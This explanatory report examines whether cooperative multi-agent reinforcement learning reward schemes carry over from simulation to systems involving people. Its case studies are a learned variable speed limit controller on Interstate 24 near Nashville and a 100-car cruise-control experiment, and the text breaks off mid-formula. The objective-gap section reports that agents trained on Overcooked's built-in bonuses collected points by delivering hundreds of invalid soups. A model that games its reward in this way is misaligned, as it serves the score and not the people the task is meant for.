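# From simulation to people: whether cooperative multi-agent reward schemes carry over to real, human-in-the-loop systems

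## How group rewards work, and what changes when people take part

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several computer programs, called agents, by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent tries an action, receives a score for the result, and over many repetitions comes to favour the actions that scored well. Because the agents act in the same environment, each one's score depends on what the others did. A designer who wants them to cooperate therefore needs a rule, called the group reward scheme, for turning the group's result into a score for each agent. Some schemes give every agent the whole group's score, while others blend the group's score with the agent's own.

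Researchers mostly design and compare these schemes in simulators, where the other participants are also programs. On real roads and in real kitchens, the other participants include people. Someone driving behind a trained car took no part in its training and receives none of its rewards, so a scheme that produced cooperation among programs may produce quite different behavior on a real road.

### The Markov game

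The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It has n agents and a state s, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars. At each step, every agent i picks an action xᵢ, giving the joint action x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, x), and agent i receives a reward rᵢ(s, x). The problem is a game because both P and rᵢ depend on the joint action, so an agent can lose reward because of what another agent did.

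An agent's policy πᵢ is the trained rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Training looks for policies that make the expected value of

rᵢ(step 0) + γ · rᵢ(step 1) + γ² · rᵢ(step 2) + …

as large as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In most applications, an agent sees only part of the state. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cooperative problem as the case where views are partial and all agents share one reward function. The time needed to find the best policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem when agents have a full view, but essentially doubly exponentially in the worst case when their views are partial. So nobody computes the best joint policy for a problem of realistic size. Training finds a decent policy instead, and the reward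 strongly influences which one.

A game with a single step is enough to compare rewards. Four players hold 10 units each. Each decides how much to put into a common pot, a bank multiplies the pot by 1.6, and all four get an equal share of the result whether they contributed or not. Economists call this a public goods game. If xᵢ is player i's contribution, that player's payoff is

uᵢ = 10 − xᵢ + 0.4 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄),

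because 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4. A contributed unit returns 0.4 to its giver, so it costs the giver 0.6 net. The other three players gain 0.4 each. The group's total therefore rises by 0.6 and its mean by 0.15. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 10 and the group with 40. If all contribute everything, each ends with 16 and the group with 64.

The payoff u comes from the game. The trainer gives the learning algorithm a reward r, which the designer can define differently from u.

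### Individual, team and mixed rewards

The individual reward leaves each agent's payoff unchanged, so rᵢ = uᵢ. Each unit an agent contributes then lowers its reward by 0.6 regardless of what the others do, so the agent learns to keep its 10 and the group total stays at 40. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, describe this as the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, give the similar example of rush-hour drivers who each seek the quickest trip and together get poor throughput, which metering lights at the on-ramps would improve.

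The team reward gives every agent the same number, computed from the group's joint result: rᵢ = G, where in this game G = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄. A contributed unit now raises the agent's reward by 0.6, and the agent learns to contribute everything. (Using the mean in place of the sum divides every reward by four and leaves the best action where it was.)

How to compute G is a design decision of its own. *s³* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, uses

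R = S · (1 − 0.25 · f),

where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and f is the fraction of the team's text allowance that the team used up. The cheapest successes earn nearly 1, the most expensive 0.75, and any failure 0. Failed teams pay no charge for text, since a charge would reward them for giving up early. The formula scores the team's best result for a reason. Adding up the agents' results would make a bigger team worth more merely for being bigger. Averaging them would reward each agent for being right itself, which encourages the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. All three versions are team rewards, and they teach different behaviour.

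A mixed reward puts a weight a on the group mean ū and the rest on the agent's own payoff:

rᵢ = (1 − a) · uᵢ + a · ū.

In the four-player game, contributing a unit changes the agent's weighted reward by −0.6 · (1 − a) + 0.15 · a, or 0.75a − 0.6. This is zero at a = 0.8, and above that weight the agent contributes everything. The threshold is high enough that an agent that weighs the group's mean and its own payoff equally still keeps all its units. For n players and a multiplier m, the threshold is (n − m)/(n − 1), so with ten players and the same multiplier it is about 0.93. Apt and Schäfer get an equivalent result from a slightly different formula, in which each player receives its own payoff plus a fraction of the group's total. The fraction needed here is (1 − 1.6/4)/(1.6 − 1) = 1. It grows with the number of players and shrinks as the multiplier rises.

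To train five agents to play the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI mixed each agent's own reward with the team's. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the weight on the team's reward "team spirit". The aim was a weight of 1, the full team reward, but a lower weight early in training gave each agent a clearer signal about its own basic skills. *Megaverse* (2021) adopted the idea for teams of two and four agents in a set of simulated tasks, raising the weight from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. This improved performance in a tower-building task but made no difference or did harm in every other task, where the agents could score fairly well while ignoring one another.

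Designers have other ingredients available too, such as a penalty for unequal payoffs (inequity aversion).

### Credit assignment and the difference reward

A team reward can do harm because it hides who did what. The credit assignment problem is working out which agent's action produced which part of a joint result. Suppose the four agents are still exploring and their contributions vary between 0 and 10. One agent's choice can change the group total by at most 6, while the other three can change it by 18. An agent that contributes when the others hold back therefore gets a low reward for the right action. With a hundred agents, each one still controls only 6 units of the total, while the others control 594.

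In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) describe a trade-off between group and individual rewards. Global rewards are noisy because they contain everyone's contribution, while local rewards speed up learning but can leave the agents short of the best group result.

Wolpert and Tumer describe two properties that a good reward should have. It should be aligned (they call this "factored"), so that any change in an agent's behaviour that raises its own reward, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed, also raises the group's score. It should also be learnable, which they measure as the ratio of how much the reward varies with the agent's own behaviour to how much it varies with everyone else's. The team reward is perfectly aligned but, in a large group, barely learnable. In general, no reward can be perfect on both counts.

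The difference reward is an attempt to get most of both. It pays each agent the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that agent:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ.

One way to define "without" is to leave the agent in the game and replace its action with a default, such as contributing nothing. In the four-player game this gives Dᵢ = 0.6 · xᵢ, and the other players' contributions cancel out entirely. Another is to remove the player along with its 10 units, which gives 10 + 0.6 · xᵢ. The incentive is the same, 0.6 per unit. The contributions cancel this cleanly because the game is simple, but the alignment between Dᵢ and G is general. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that nothing agent i does can change G₋ᵢ, so it can raise Dᵢ only by raising G. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003) adds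 that one reward of this type is usually far easier to learn from than a team reward.

However, G₋ᵢ describes something that did not happen. A simulator can rerun the step with agent i's action replaced, but nobody can rerun the last ten seconds on a real motorway with one car behaving differently. Even in simulation, this takes a separate run for every agent, and Foerster and colleagues warn that a sensible default action can be hard to choose. Foerster and colleagues instead train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each joint action is, and compare the agent's action with the average over its alternatives. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020) compute the difference directly when they know the reward function and train a network to estimate it when they don't.

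Reward shaping raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, and each reward has to be assigned to one or more agents. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested this in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare soup. In their layout, a counter separates the cooks, and one has to pass ingredients to the other. When the cooks split the intermediate bonuses, the team's average score was 65.6. When each bonus went only to the cook who performed the step, the average was 0.4, although the team's bonuses added up to the same amount per step. The cook who supplied the ingredients earned nothing for passing them and stopped doing it. The effect requires a learning algorithm that keeps a separate reward for each agent, because the team total is the same under both schemes.

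### Information that exists only in training

The critic in Foerster and colleagues' method receives the true state of the whole game. The agents' policies receive only their own observations. This is a deliberate division of labour, and Amato describes it as the most common arrangement in the field: centralised training, typically in a simulator, followed by decentralised execution. During training the algorithm may use anything it can get, including the other agents' observations and policies. Afterwards the designer discards the critic, and each agent acts on what it can observe alone. (The extra information is less of an advantage than people often assume. Amato notes that methods with a centralised critic often do about as well as methods without one, and sometimes worse.)

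The reward is also information used in training. In the four-player game, the trainer needs all four payoffs to compute the group mean, but a trained agent may receive no information except that it holds 10 units. Unless the agents keep learning after deployment, the reward no longer needs to be computed, and any effect it had must persist in the policies they learned.

### A person takes the fourth seat

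Suppose three agents, trained with the team reward, play with one person. The agents contribute 10 each, and the pot grows to 48. The person keeps 10 and takes a quarter of the pot, ending with 22, while the agents end with 12 each. The total is 58, down from the 64 that four agents would have reached.

If the person had contributed as well, everyone would have ended with 16, and the person would have been 6 units worse off. No change to the agents' reward alters that, because that reward is used only to train the agents. If the designer raises the weight a from 0.8 to 1, or switches to a difference reward, the person still faces a choice between 22 and 16.

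Whether people would actually keep their units is an empirical question. Apt and Schäfer cite many experiments in which people cooperate in games like this one more than standard theory predicts, but those are mostly games among people. *The art of compensation* (2024) cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which concluded that people act more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial, and try to exploit them. It also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to contribute enough to avoid a shared risk. Replacing three of the people with agents that had succeeded in earlier rounds of the research made the groups no more successful but raised the remaining humans' average payoff, much the same pattern as the 22 and the 12.

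The largest of these experiments also suggests that the effect outlasts the game. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told 4,171 participants whether their partner was a bot or a human. People cooperated less with bots, and then less with the next human they met. Bots that played tit-for-tat, answering each move in kind, promoted cooperation. By contrast, *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (2023) reports that labelling the bots as bots made no significant difference to the group's wealth or satisfaction, but that check had 128 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect.

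Agents can also change what people do by other means. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found more cooperation when participants handed their decisions to an agent, though the benefit was weaker in groups that mixed agents with people who played for themselves. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) ran a public goods game with 1,024 people and added bots that intervened in who was connected to whom. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, a better result than the other bot strategies they tried achieved. Unlike a generous agent in the four-player game, these bots changed the people's situation.

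### Three gaps and four roles

Three differences between simulation and reality can spoil a result, and they call for different remedies.

The dynamics gap is the difference between how the simulator behaves physically and how the world does, including sensors and delays. Suppose the real pot leaks, so the multiplier is 0.9 instead of the simulator's 1.6. Agents trained to contribute will still contribute, and four of them will turn 40 units into 36.

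The population gap is the difference between the simulated participants an agent trained with and the people it meets. It can exist even if the pot works perfectly. For example, agents that trained only with steady contributors have never met anyone who keeps everything. Adding such a player to the simulator would not be enough if that player kept everything no matter what the agent did. An agent with a team reward would still do best to contribute every time, since each unit adds 0.6 to the total. Holding back can increase the team reward only in repeated play with a partner who responds to it, as real people may. The simulated partners therefore have to respond too before an agent can learn anything like tit-for-tat.

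The objective gap is the difference between what the reward measures and what the people affected want. In the Overcooked kitchen simulator, the built-in bonuses give 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, deliverable or not. Agents that Urgun and Gungor trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups over 150 test episodes. All were invalid, and 386 contained one onion where the order called for three. The gap can also appear when rewards work as intended. An aligned reward guarantees that an agent's gain never lowers the group's score, but Wolpert and Tumer point out that a particular member may still lose badly while the total rises.

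People can also take different roles in the game. A partner acts in the same task as the agents. The person in the fourth seat is a partner, and supplies one of the xᵢ by a rule that nobody trained. A bystander is outside the team but is affected by it and reacts, like a driver behind a trained car. The model includes this person in P(s′ | s, x), the environment's response. A recipient gets whatever share the agents allocate. The objective gap matters most for recipients, because G is supposed to measure their welfare. An operator can override an agent, so the action that reaches the environment may differ from the one the policy chose. If an operator caps each agent's contribution at 5 while the person in the fourth seat keeps everything, the total is 49, which reflects the policies and the operator together.

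One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who receives an allocation and then decides how much to put back is both a recipient and a partner, and a reward that treats them only as a recipient doesn't account for that decision.

### Policy transfer and reward-scheme transfer

"It worked in the real world" can mean that the trained policy transferred, behaving about as well in the new setting as it did in simulation. It can also mean that the reward scheme transferred, so that it would still outperform its rivals if designers used each scheme to train new policies for the new setting.

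The policies fail with the leaking pot because they keep contributing at a loss, but the team reward still works. Agents trained with it on the leaking pot would learn to keep their units and finish with 40.

When a person takes the fourth seat, by contrast, the three policies transfer, because they do exactly what they did in training. Whether the team reward is still the better choice depends on the alternative and the measure. Agents trained on the individual reward would keep everything, and the group would finish with 40. The team reward produces a higher total (58) and leaves each agent with more (12 against 10). But it is less equal, since the person ends up with nearly twice as much as each agent, while the individual reward leaves all four players with 10. A field test of one policy trained on one reward can show that the policy transfers, but it can't settle any of these comparisons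 because it doesn't test another reward.

Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, tested the reward separately from the policy. A language model wrote a reward program for a family of simulated tasks. Urgun then froze the program and used it to train new policies from scratch on tasks the language model had no access to. In simulated battles of ten units against eleven, policies trained on the frozen reward won 96.1% of the time, compared with 27.3% for policies trained on the simulator's default reward. In ten-against-ten battles with randomly drawn units, the win rates were 83.6% and 74.6%.

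In the same experiments, a language model also wrote a comparison reward, which it revised using only standard training statistics. This reward easily beat the default in the first kind of battle, 87.6% to 27.3%, but lost to it in the second, 70.8% to 74.6%. The reward, learning algorithm and training budget were the same in both, and every participant was a program. Each reward came from a single search, so the exact margins deserve some caution, but the ranking of the two rewards changed between two tasks that look closely related.

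## Sixty-seven speed-limit controllers on a Nashville motorway

Variable speed limits change with the traffic. As drivers approach a queue, overhead signs lower the limit step by step, so that they reach the back of it slowly enough to stop. On 8 March 2024 the Tennessee Department of Transportation handed control of such signs on 17 miles of Interstate 24 (I-24), between Nashville and Murfreesboro, to a policy that researchers at Vanderbilt University had trained by MARL in a simulator. The stretch has 67 gantries, the frames that carry the signs over the road. There are 34 for traffic towards Nashville (westbound) and 33 for traffic away from it, about half a mile apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed…*, describe this as the first field deployment of its kind, and count about 35 million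 decisions on 28 million trips in six months. (In November 2022 the same road had carried a test of 100 cars with learned speed controllers, the subject of the next section.)

Each gantry, rather than each driver, is an agent, and drivers can ignore the signs. Before the learned policy, a hand-written algorithm set the limits on the same road, starting when the signs came on in June 2023.

### What a gantry observes and what it earns

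The reward comes from *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by largely the same group. With the gantries numbered from the downstream end, a driver at gantry i reaches gantry i − 1 next. Each agent receives five numbers: the traffic's speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor) at its own roadside radar, the same two readings from the next radar upstream, and the limit just chosen at gantry i − 1. That limit is available because the agents choose in turn, starting downstream. The agent then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

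Its reward at each step is

rᵢ = 0.2 · Aᵢ + 0.3 · Sᵢ + 0.5 · Mᵢ.

- Adaptability, Aᵢ, is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is 0.
- Safety, Sᵢ, depends on the next sign. A gradual step earns a bonus, such as 50 ahead of a 40. A drop of more than 10 mph costs 2 · (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)/10, where a is the limit shown. If the next sign shows 30, then 30 and 40 both earn 0.
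- Mobility, Mᵢ, is (e^(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1), where v is the measured traffic speed, counted up to 70. This gives 0 at a standstill, 0.38 at 35 mph and 1 at 70.

The weights are a misleading guide to which reward terms matter most. Failing to show 30 mph in a jam subtracts 0.2 · 10 = 2 from the reward, four times the most that mobility can add in a step. Showing 70 mph half a mile before a 40 mph sign subtracts 0.3 · 6 = 1.8.

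The safety term rewards speed limits that change in orderly steps along the motorway. No term counts crashes, and training doesn't test whether those steps prevent them, so there could be an objective gap even if everything else works.

Each gantry earns its own reward, calculated from its own sensor and its neighbour's sign, rather than sharing a team reward. An earlier version of the design, with a coarser choice of limits, also had rewards for the corridor as a whole, but Zhang and colleagues dropped them because the local terms alone worked better. Apart from a search over the three weights, this is the only comparison of reward schemes they describe, and they made it in simulation.

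Cooperation enters partly through the safety term, which ties each sign to the next, and partly through a central critic during training. The critic seems to have mattered. When the researchers trained agents on the same reward with only independent critics, those agents failed to show 30 in a jam about 55 times per simulated run, against 19 with the central critic. (Amato's observation that central critics often make no difference evidently has exceptions.)

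### Eight agents on a simulated road

The agents were trained in TransModeler, a commercial program that simulates each vehicle separately. The simulated road was a seven-mile, four-lane stretch of I-24 westbound with a busy on-ramp. Agents at eight gantries upstream of the ramp learned to set speed limits, while the other gantries stayed at the maximum limit. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the road, enough to jam the merge. Half as many entered in the second hour, so the agents trained on a jam both forming and clearing. One training run took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer.

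Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, and the rest drove according to TransModeler's default model. The researchers expected low compliance around Nashville, but they note that the effective compliance rate is higher because an obedient car also slows the cars behind it.

Because all the agents share one network, the researchers could copy it to 34 gantries on 17 miles of simulated motorway without retraining. They ran three scenarios ten times each: two bottlenecks with 5% compliance, one bottleneck with 50%, and one with 100%. In every scenario the queue was shortest with no speed control. At 5% compliance, the longest queue was 1.3 times as long under the learned policy as with no control, and 1.5 times as long under the hand-written rule. At full compliance, it was 4.1 times as long under the learned policy and 7.4 times as long under the rule.

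Zhang and colleagues expected this because their simulated road had no capacity drop, the loss of throughput that can occur at a bottleneck once a queue forms. Avoiding that loss is one of the main ways lower speed limits can speed up traffic. The agents therefore learned in a simulation where slowing drivers could smooth traffic but not shorten the queue.

The abstract's main result, a 58.6% gain in mobility over the older rule, matches the scenario with 50% compliance. At 5% compliance, the rate the researchers thought realistic for this road, the queue was only about 14% shorter than under the older rule, though that scenario also had the second bottleneck. The two algorithms smoothed traffic about equally, each cutting the variation in speed between neighbouring sensors by more than half.

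### From simulated data to real data

In the open-loop test that came next, the policy received real sensor data and chose speed limits that no driver saw. On data from 8 January 2024, it lowered the limits ahead of the morning's stop-and-go waves, which the simulator had not specifically generated, and it responded sensibly to a crash at about 9:10. This kind of test can catch absurd outputs, but it can't show how drivers would have responded to the limits.

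In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far the agents' real observations were from the simulated ones. They drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and each of ten real westbound rush hours. For every pair of samples, they computed the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The simulated runs were nearly identical to one another, the real days differed more from one another, and the real and simulated samples differed most.

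Some of this is clearly a dynamics gap. In training, each gantry had a sensor that reported once a minute, whereas on the road the sensors are elsewhere and their readings are averaged over 90 seconds. But the speed at a sensor also depends on who is driving, so the distance reflects both the dynamics gap and the population gap. Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude that the policy is robust to the mismatch because fixed rules seldom had to override it. That seems to me weak evidence by the standards of any other engineering field, because the rules check the signs and not how traffic responds.

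Gu and Han (2025), of the University of Tennessee, came closest to measuring how drivers responded. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, they compared traffic speeds with the posted limits between September 2023 and April 2024, mostly under the older algorithm. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane, low and erratic in the fast lane, and worse among morning commuters into Nashville than in the afternoon traffic out. A car stuck in a jam counts as obeying, so these rates can't be compared with the simulator's 5%, and the size of the population gap remains unknown.

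### The action mask and the three safety guards

United States rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when the signs are slowing traffic down. The safety term encourages this but can't guarantee it. The researchers therefore added an action mask, which removes every limit more than 10 mph above the next sign's before the policy chooses. Three safety guards then adjust the choice:

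- **Speed matching** applies to choices of 30 and 70. If the policy picks 30, the sign shows the traffic's speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, or the next sign's limit plus 10 if that is lower. If the policy picks 70 on a crowded road, the sign shows the rounded-up speed.
- **The maximum-limit guard** caps the sign at the local legal maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places.
- **The debounce guard** removes isolated peaks, such as the 60 in the sequence 30, 60, 50. It lowers the middle sign to the higher of its two neighbours in the 2025 paper's formula, and to the lower one in the 2024 paper's.

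In this invented example, there are short jams at gantries D and F. Drivers travel from A to G, and the system works from G back to A.

| Gantry | Traffic speed | Policy's choice after the mask | Sign shows | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 60 | 60 | |
| B | 64 | 50 | 50 | |
| C | 47 | 30 | 40 | Speed matching |
| D | 22 | 30 | 30 | |
| E | 48 | 40 | 30 | Debounce |
| F | 21 | 30 | 30 | |
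| G | 68 | 70 | 55 | Maximum limit |

At gantry B, the mask had already removed 60 and 70 mph from the policy's options because the sign at gantry C would show 40 mph. At C, the policy chose a limit that was too low for traffic moving at 47 mph, so the guard raised it as far as the sign at gantry D allowed. Four of the seven gantries showed the limit the policy had chosen.

### Traffic waves that the signs may not dissolve

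Speed matching meets a requirement of the traffic management centre, whose staff want limits they can easily explain to motorists. Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that it rules out "more exotic wave dissipation designs".

A stop-and-go wave is a jam that travels backwards along the road as cars join its tail and leave from its head. It persists as long as cars join at least as fast as they leave. One remedy is to slow free-flowing traffic well upstream, so that fewer cars reach the tail each minute and the jam shrinks. Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite SPECIALIST, an algorithm based on the theory of such waves, which resolved nearly 80% of them when active on a 14 km stretch of the Dutch A12.

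The remedy needs a low limit where traffic is fast. Suppose the policy picks 30 to hold back cars moving at 65 mph, and the next sign shows 70. Speed matching compares 80 with 70, takes the lower, and the sign shows 70. If the designers wrote a new reward that paid only for dissolved waves and trained a new policy on it, the sign would still show 70. (The formula leaves choices of 40, 50 and 60 alone, so a gentler version of the remedy could get through, though it would go against the requirement behind the formula.)

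*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that speed-limit control could have removed 1,234 of the 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay (58.5%) on 5.6 km of this corridor over eight congested days. The daily share ranged from 17% to 89%. The estimate is calculated from recorded traffic, so it doesn't show whether Nashville drivers would slow to 30 on an open road.

In ordinary use, the guard can also post a limit that the reward penalises. When traffic moves at 33 mph, the adaptability term penalises every limit except 30. A policy that has learned this picks 30, but speed matching rounds 33 up and posts 40. The same happens whenever traffic moves at between 30 and 35 mph.

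### How often the policy's choice stood

Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often the policy's choice reached the sign unchanged between 8 March and 8 September 2024.

| | All gantries | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

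The difference between the columns comes from treating the agents as identical. They share one network, trained on a road where every maximum was 70, and the local maximum isn't one of its five inputs. Six westbound gantries near central Nashville have lower maximums. When the road is clear, the policy picks 70 there and the maximum-limit guard replaces it. Those six are 17.6% of the westbound gantries, and the guard changed 16.1% of westbound decisions, so it must have changed about nine in ten decisions at those signs. (For the eastbound side, the 2024 paper lists four such gantries and the 2025 paper six.) The correction is harmless, since "no restriction" means 55 in one place and 70 in another.

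The peak-hour rows are more informative than the 98%, because on an empty road at night a policy that always chose 70 would never trigger a guard at a 70 mph gantry. In the eastbound peak, when the choice matters, speed matching replaced 11.7% of the choices even at those gantries. The percentages also count a choice as the policy's own after the mask has narrowed the options, so they don't show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask. In simulation such violations were rare, at about two or fewer per three-hour run.

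### Warnings, judged by radar and by cameras

A stronger test is whether drivers were warned before they met slow traffic. Whenever a car drops below 30 mph between two gantries, the gantry it has just passed should have shown 30. Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this for 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using 276 cameras that track individual vehicles on about four miles of the road. The older rule ran open-loop on data from the same mornings, so both algorithms were tested on the same traffic.

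The learned policy gave a correct warning in 88.6% of cases and the older rule in 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% for the learned policy and 1.7% for the older rule.

When the researchers judged the learned policy by the system's own radar, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, which hides short slow spells. If the policy misses a slow spell for this reason, scoring it with the same radar data won't reveal the miss. Using camera speeds instead of radar speeds as the policy's input raised its real success rate to 94.0%, so nearly half of the missed warnings came from the sensors. Studies rarely quantify part of a dynamics gap in this way.

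The policy also responded faster to unusual events such as crashes, taking under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older rule and more than nine minutes for the traffic centre's own records. Some staff now use the signs as an incident alarm. But part of the gain over the older rule may come from a cut in the activation threshold from three minutes to 30 seconds, mentioned in the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025).

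The policy did well on a measure close to what the adaptability term rewards. But it was compared with a hand-written rule, so the results don't show that this reward was better than another. Comparing rewards on this measure would have taken fairly little extra work, because a policy trained on a different reward could have run open-loop on the same mornings.

### The 26% fall in crashes

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the system lowered the crash rate by 26%. That estimate is based on crashes in the year before the signs came on, in June 2023, and the year after. The researchers separated crashes near an active sign, meaning one that showed less than the maximum speed limit, from all others. For the earlier year, when there were no signs, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to find out when signs would have been active.

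| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the 14% fall plus the 12% rise. The total hardly moved.

A more defensible calculation gives a similar number. Crashes near inactive signs rose by 12%. If crashes near active signs would otherwise have risen by the same proportion, to 20.7 a month, then the observed 15.8 is 24% lower than expected. But this uses crashes in free-flowing traffic to predict crashes around queues, and the two tend to have different causes.

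The result is also sensitive to how crashes are sorted. Moving fewer than three a month from "active" to "inactive" would produce the whole pattern. This could happen if, for example, the replay for the earlier year used the quicker learned policy, while most of the later year's records came from the slower rule. Chance is another possible explanation. The twelve-month total fell from about 221 crashes to 190, and two years with the same underlying risk would differ by 20 or more about a third of the time.

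Even a real fall in crashes would be weak evidence about the learned policy, which ran for only the last 15 weeks of the later year. Zhang and colleagues (2025) say they pooled data from the two algorithms to get a larger sample, and they call the analysis preliminary. Later summaries are less careful. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) has a headline crediting the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes on the corridor.

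The speed-limit signs themselves may well have helped. Traffic on I-24 grew by 6.6%, and the Tennessee Department of Transportation reports that crashes rose by about 19% on I-65 south of Nashville and 9% on I-40 to the east. A flat crash total on I-24 therefore looks like an improvement, but lane-closure signs went live on the same day as the speed limits and may account for part of it.

### Later evaluations and present status

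The Tennessee Department of Transportation also split the crashes by phase, comparing each phase with the average for the same months in earlier years.

| Phase | Limits set by | Primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Hand-written rule | 448 → 369 (−18%) | 198 → 164 (−17%) |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Hand-written rule, in the new software | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 359 → 359 (0%) |
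| March to December 2024 | Learned policy | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) | 662 → 510 (−23%) |

This is the closest thing to a comparison of the two algorithms' effects on crashes, and the learned policy does well, particularly on rear-end crashes. But the two phases under hand-written rules differ by 17 percentage points, about as much as the improvement in the learned policy's phase. In that last phase, serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 and the average westbound trip took 7% longer. The Department never switched the system off to collect comparison data because it did not want to deprive the public of the possible benefits.

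Crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, the traffic centre's database contained 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected, and 36% appeared in neither that database nor the state's main crash database.

Gu and Han used other Nashville motorways to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the new signs. They estimate 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes and 3.8% fewer crashes with only property damage. They also report an 18.1% fall in serious-injury crashes, but this is doubtful because the same table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.3, which would be an increase. Secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier crash, fell 18% over two years, from 213 to 174. Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reported a 50% fall in the first year.

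Mobility carries half the weight in the reward, and it got worse on the road. Gu and Han found that typical peak-hour delay rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile westbound and rose less eastbound. Congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They attributed this to the system's cautious settings. Growing traffic probably contributed, but the simulator had also produced longer queues under every form of control.

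How much this matters depends on how one weighs time against safety. The Department's report estimates $4.98 of benefit for every dollar spent on the corridor, and Gu and Han estimate $1.13. The Department counted savings from prevented deaths and reduced delay, which Gu and Han left out. The two analyses also used different time spans and discount rates.

Gu and Han evaluated the signs but not the AI system, which they say was deployed in late summer 2025. The other accounts date the deployment to March 2024, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the learned policy as still in operation. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page lists the project as in its second phase, with staff managing the motorway and preparing a system for the parallel main road. It is unclear which algorithm sets the limits today.

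## One hundred cars trained to save fuel for the traffic behind them

When a car slows early for a jam and lets a gap open, the gap absorbs some of the braking ahead and gives the cars behind a smoother ride. Researchers tested this in November 2022 in the MegaVanderTest, on the same motorway where the learned policy took over the speed-limit signs sixteen months later. They put up to 100 Nissan Rogues into Nashville's morning traffic, each with a cruise control that took its settings from a trained policy. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained and tested the policy in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. In *Control of multi-agent systems*, Piccoli (2023), who helped run the experiment, calls it the largest traffic experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway to that date.

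The policy controlled only speed and following distance, while a recruited driver steered. The reward depended mostly on the fuel burned by bystanders driving behind.

### How following drivers make a wave

A stop-and-go wave can start without a crash or a lane closure. A driver reacts slightly late when the car ahead slows, and has to brake a little harder to keep a safe gap. The next driver brakes harder still, and eventually a car farther back stops. Piccoli shows these waves appearing and persisting among 22 simulated cars on an unobstructed circular road.

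Jang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people drove round a real circular track. One car with a hand-written controller cut the variance of speeds by 50–80% and fuel use by 20–40%. The setting was favourable, though. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that waves on such tracks were roughly ten times as frequent per mile as on real motorways.

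In the simulator used for the Nashville cars, the human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how one car follows another. It sets each driver's acceleration to

A · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and s the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap s\* is

s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + v·Δv / (2√(AB))),

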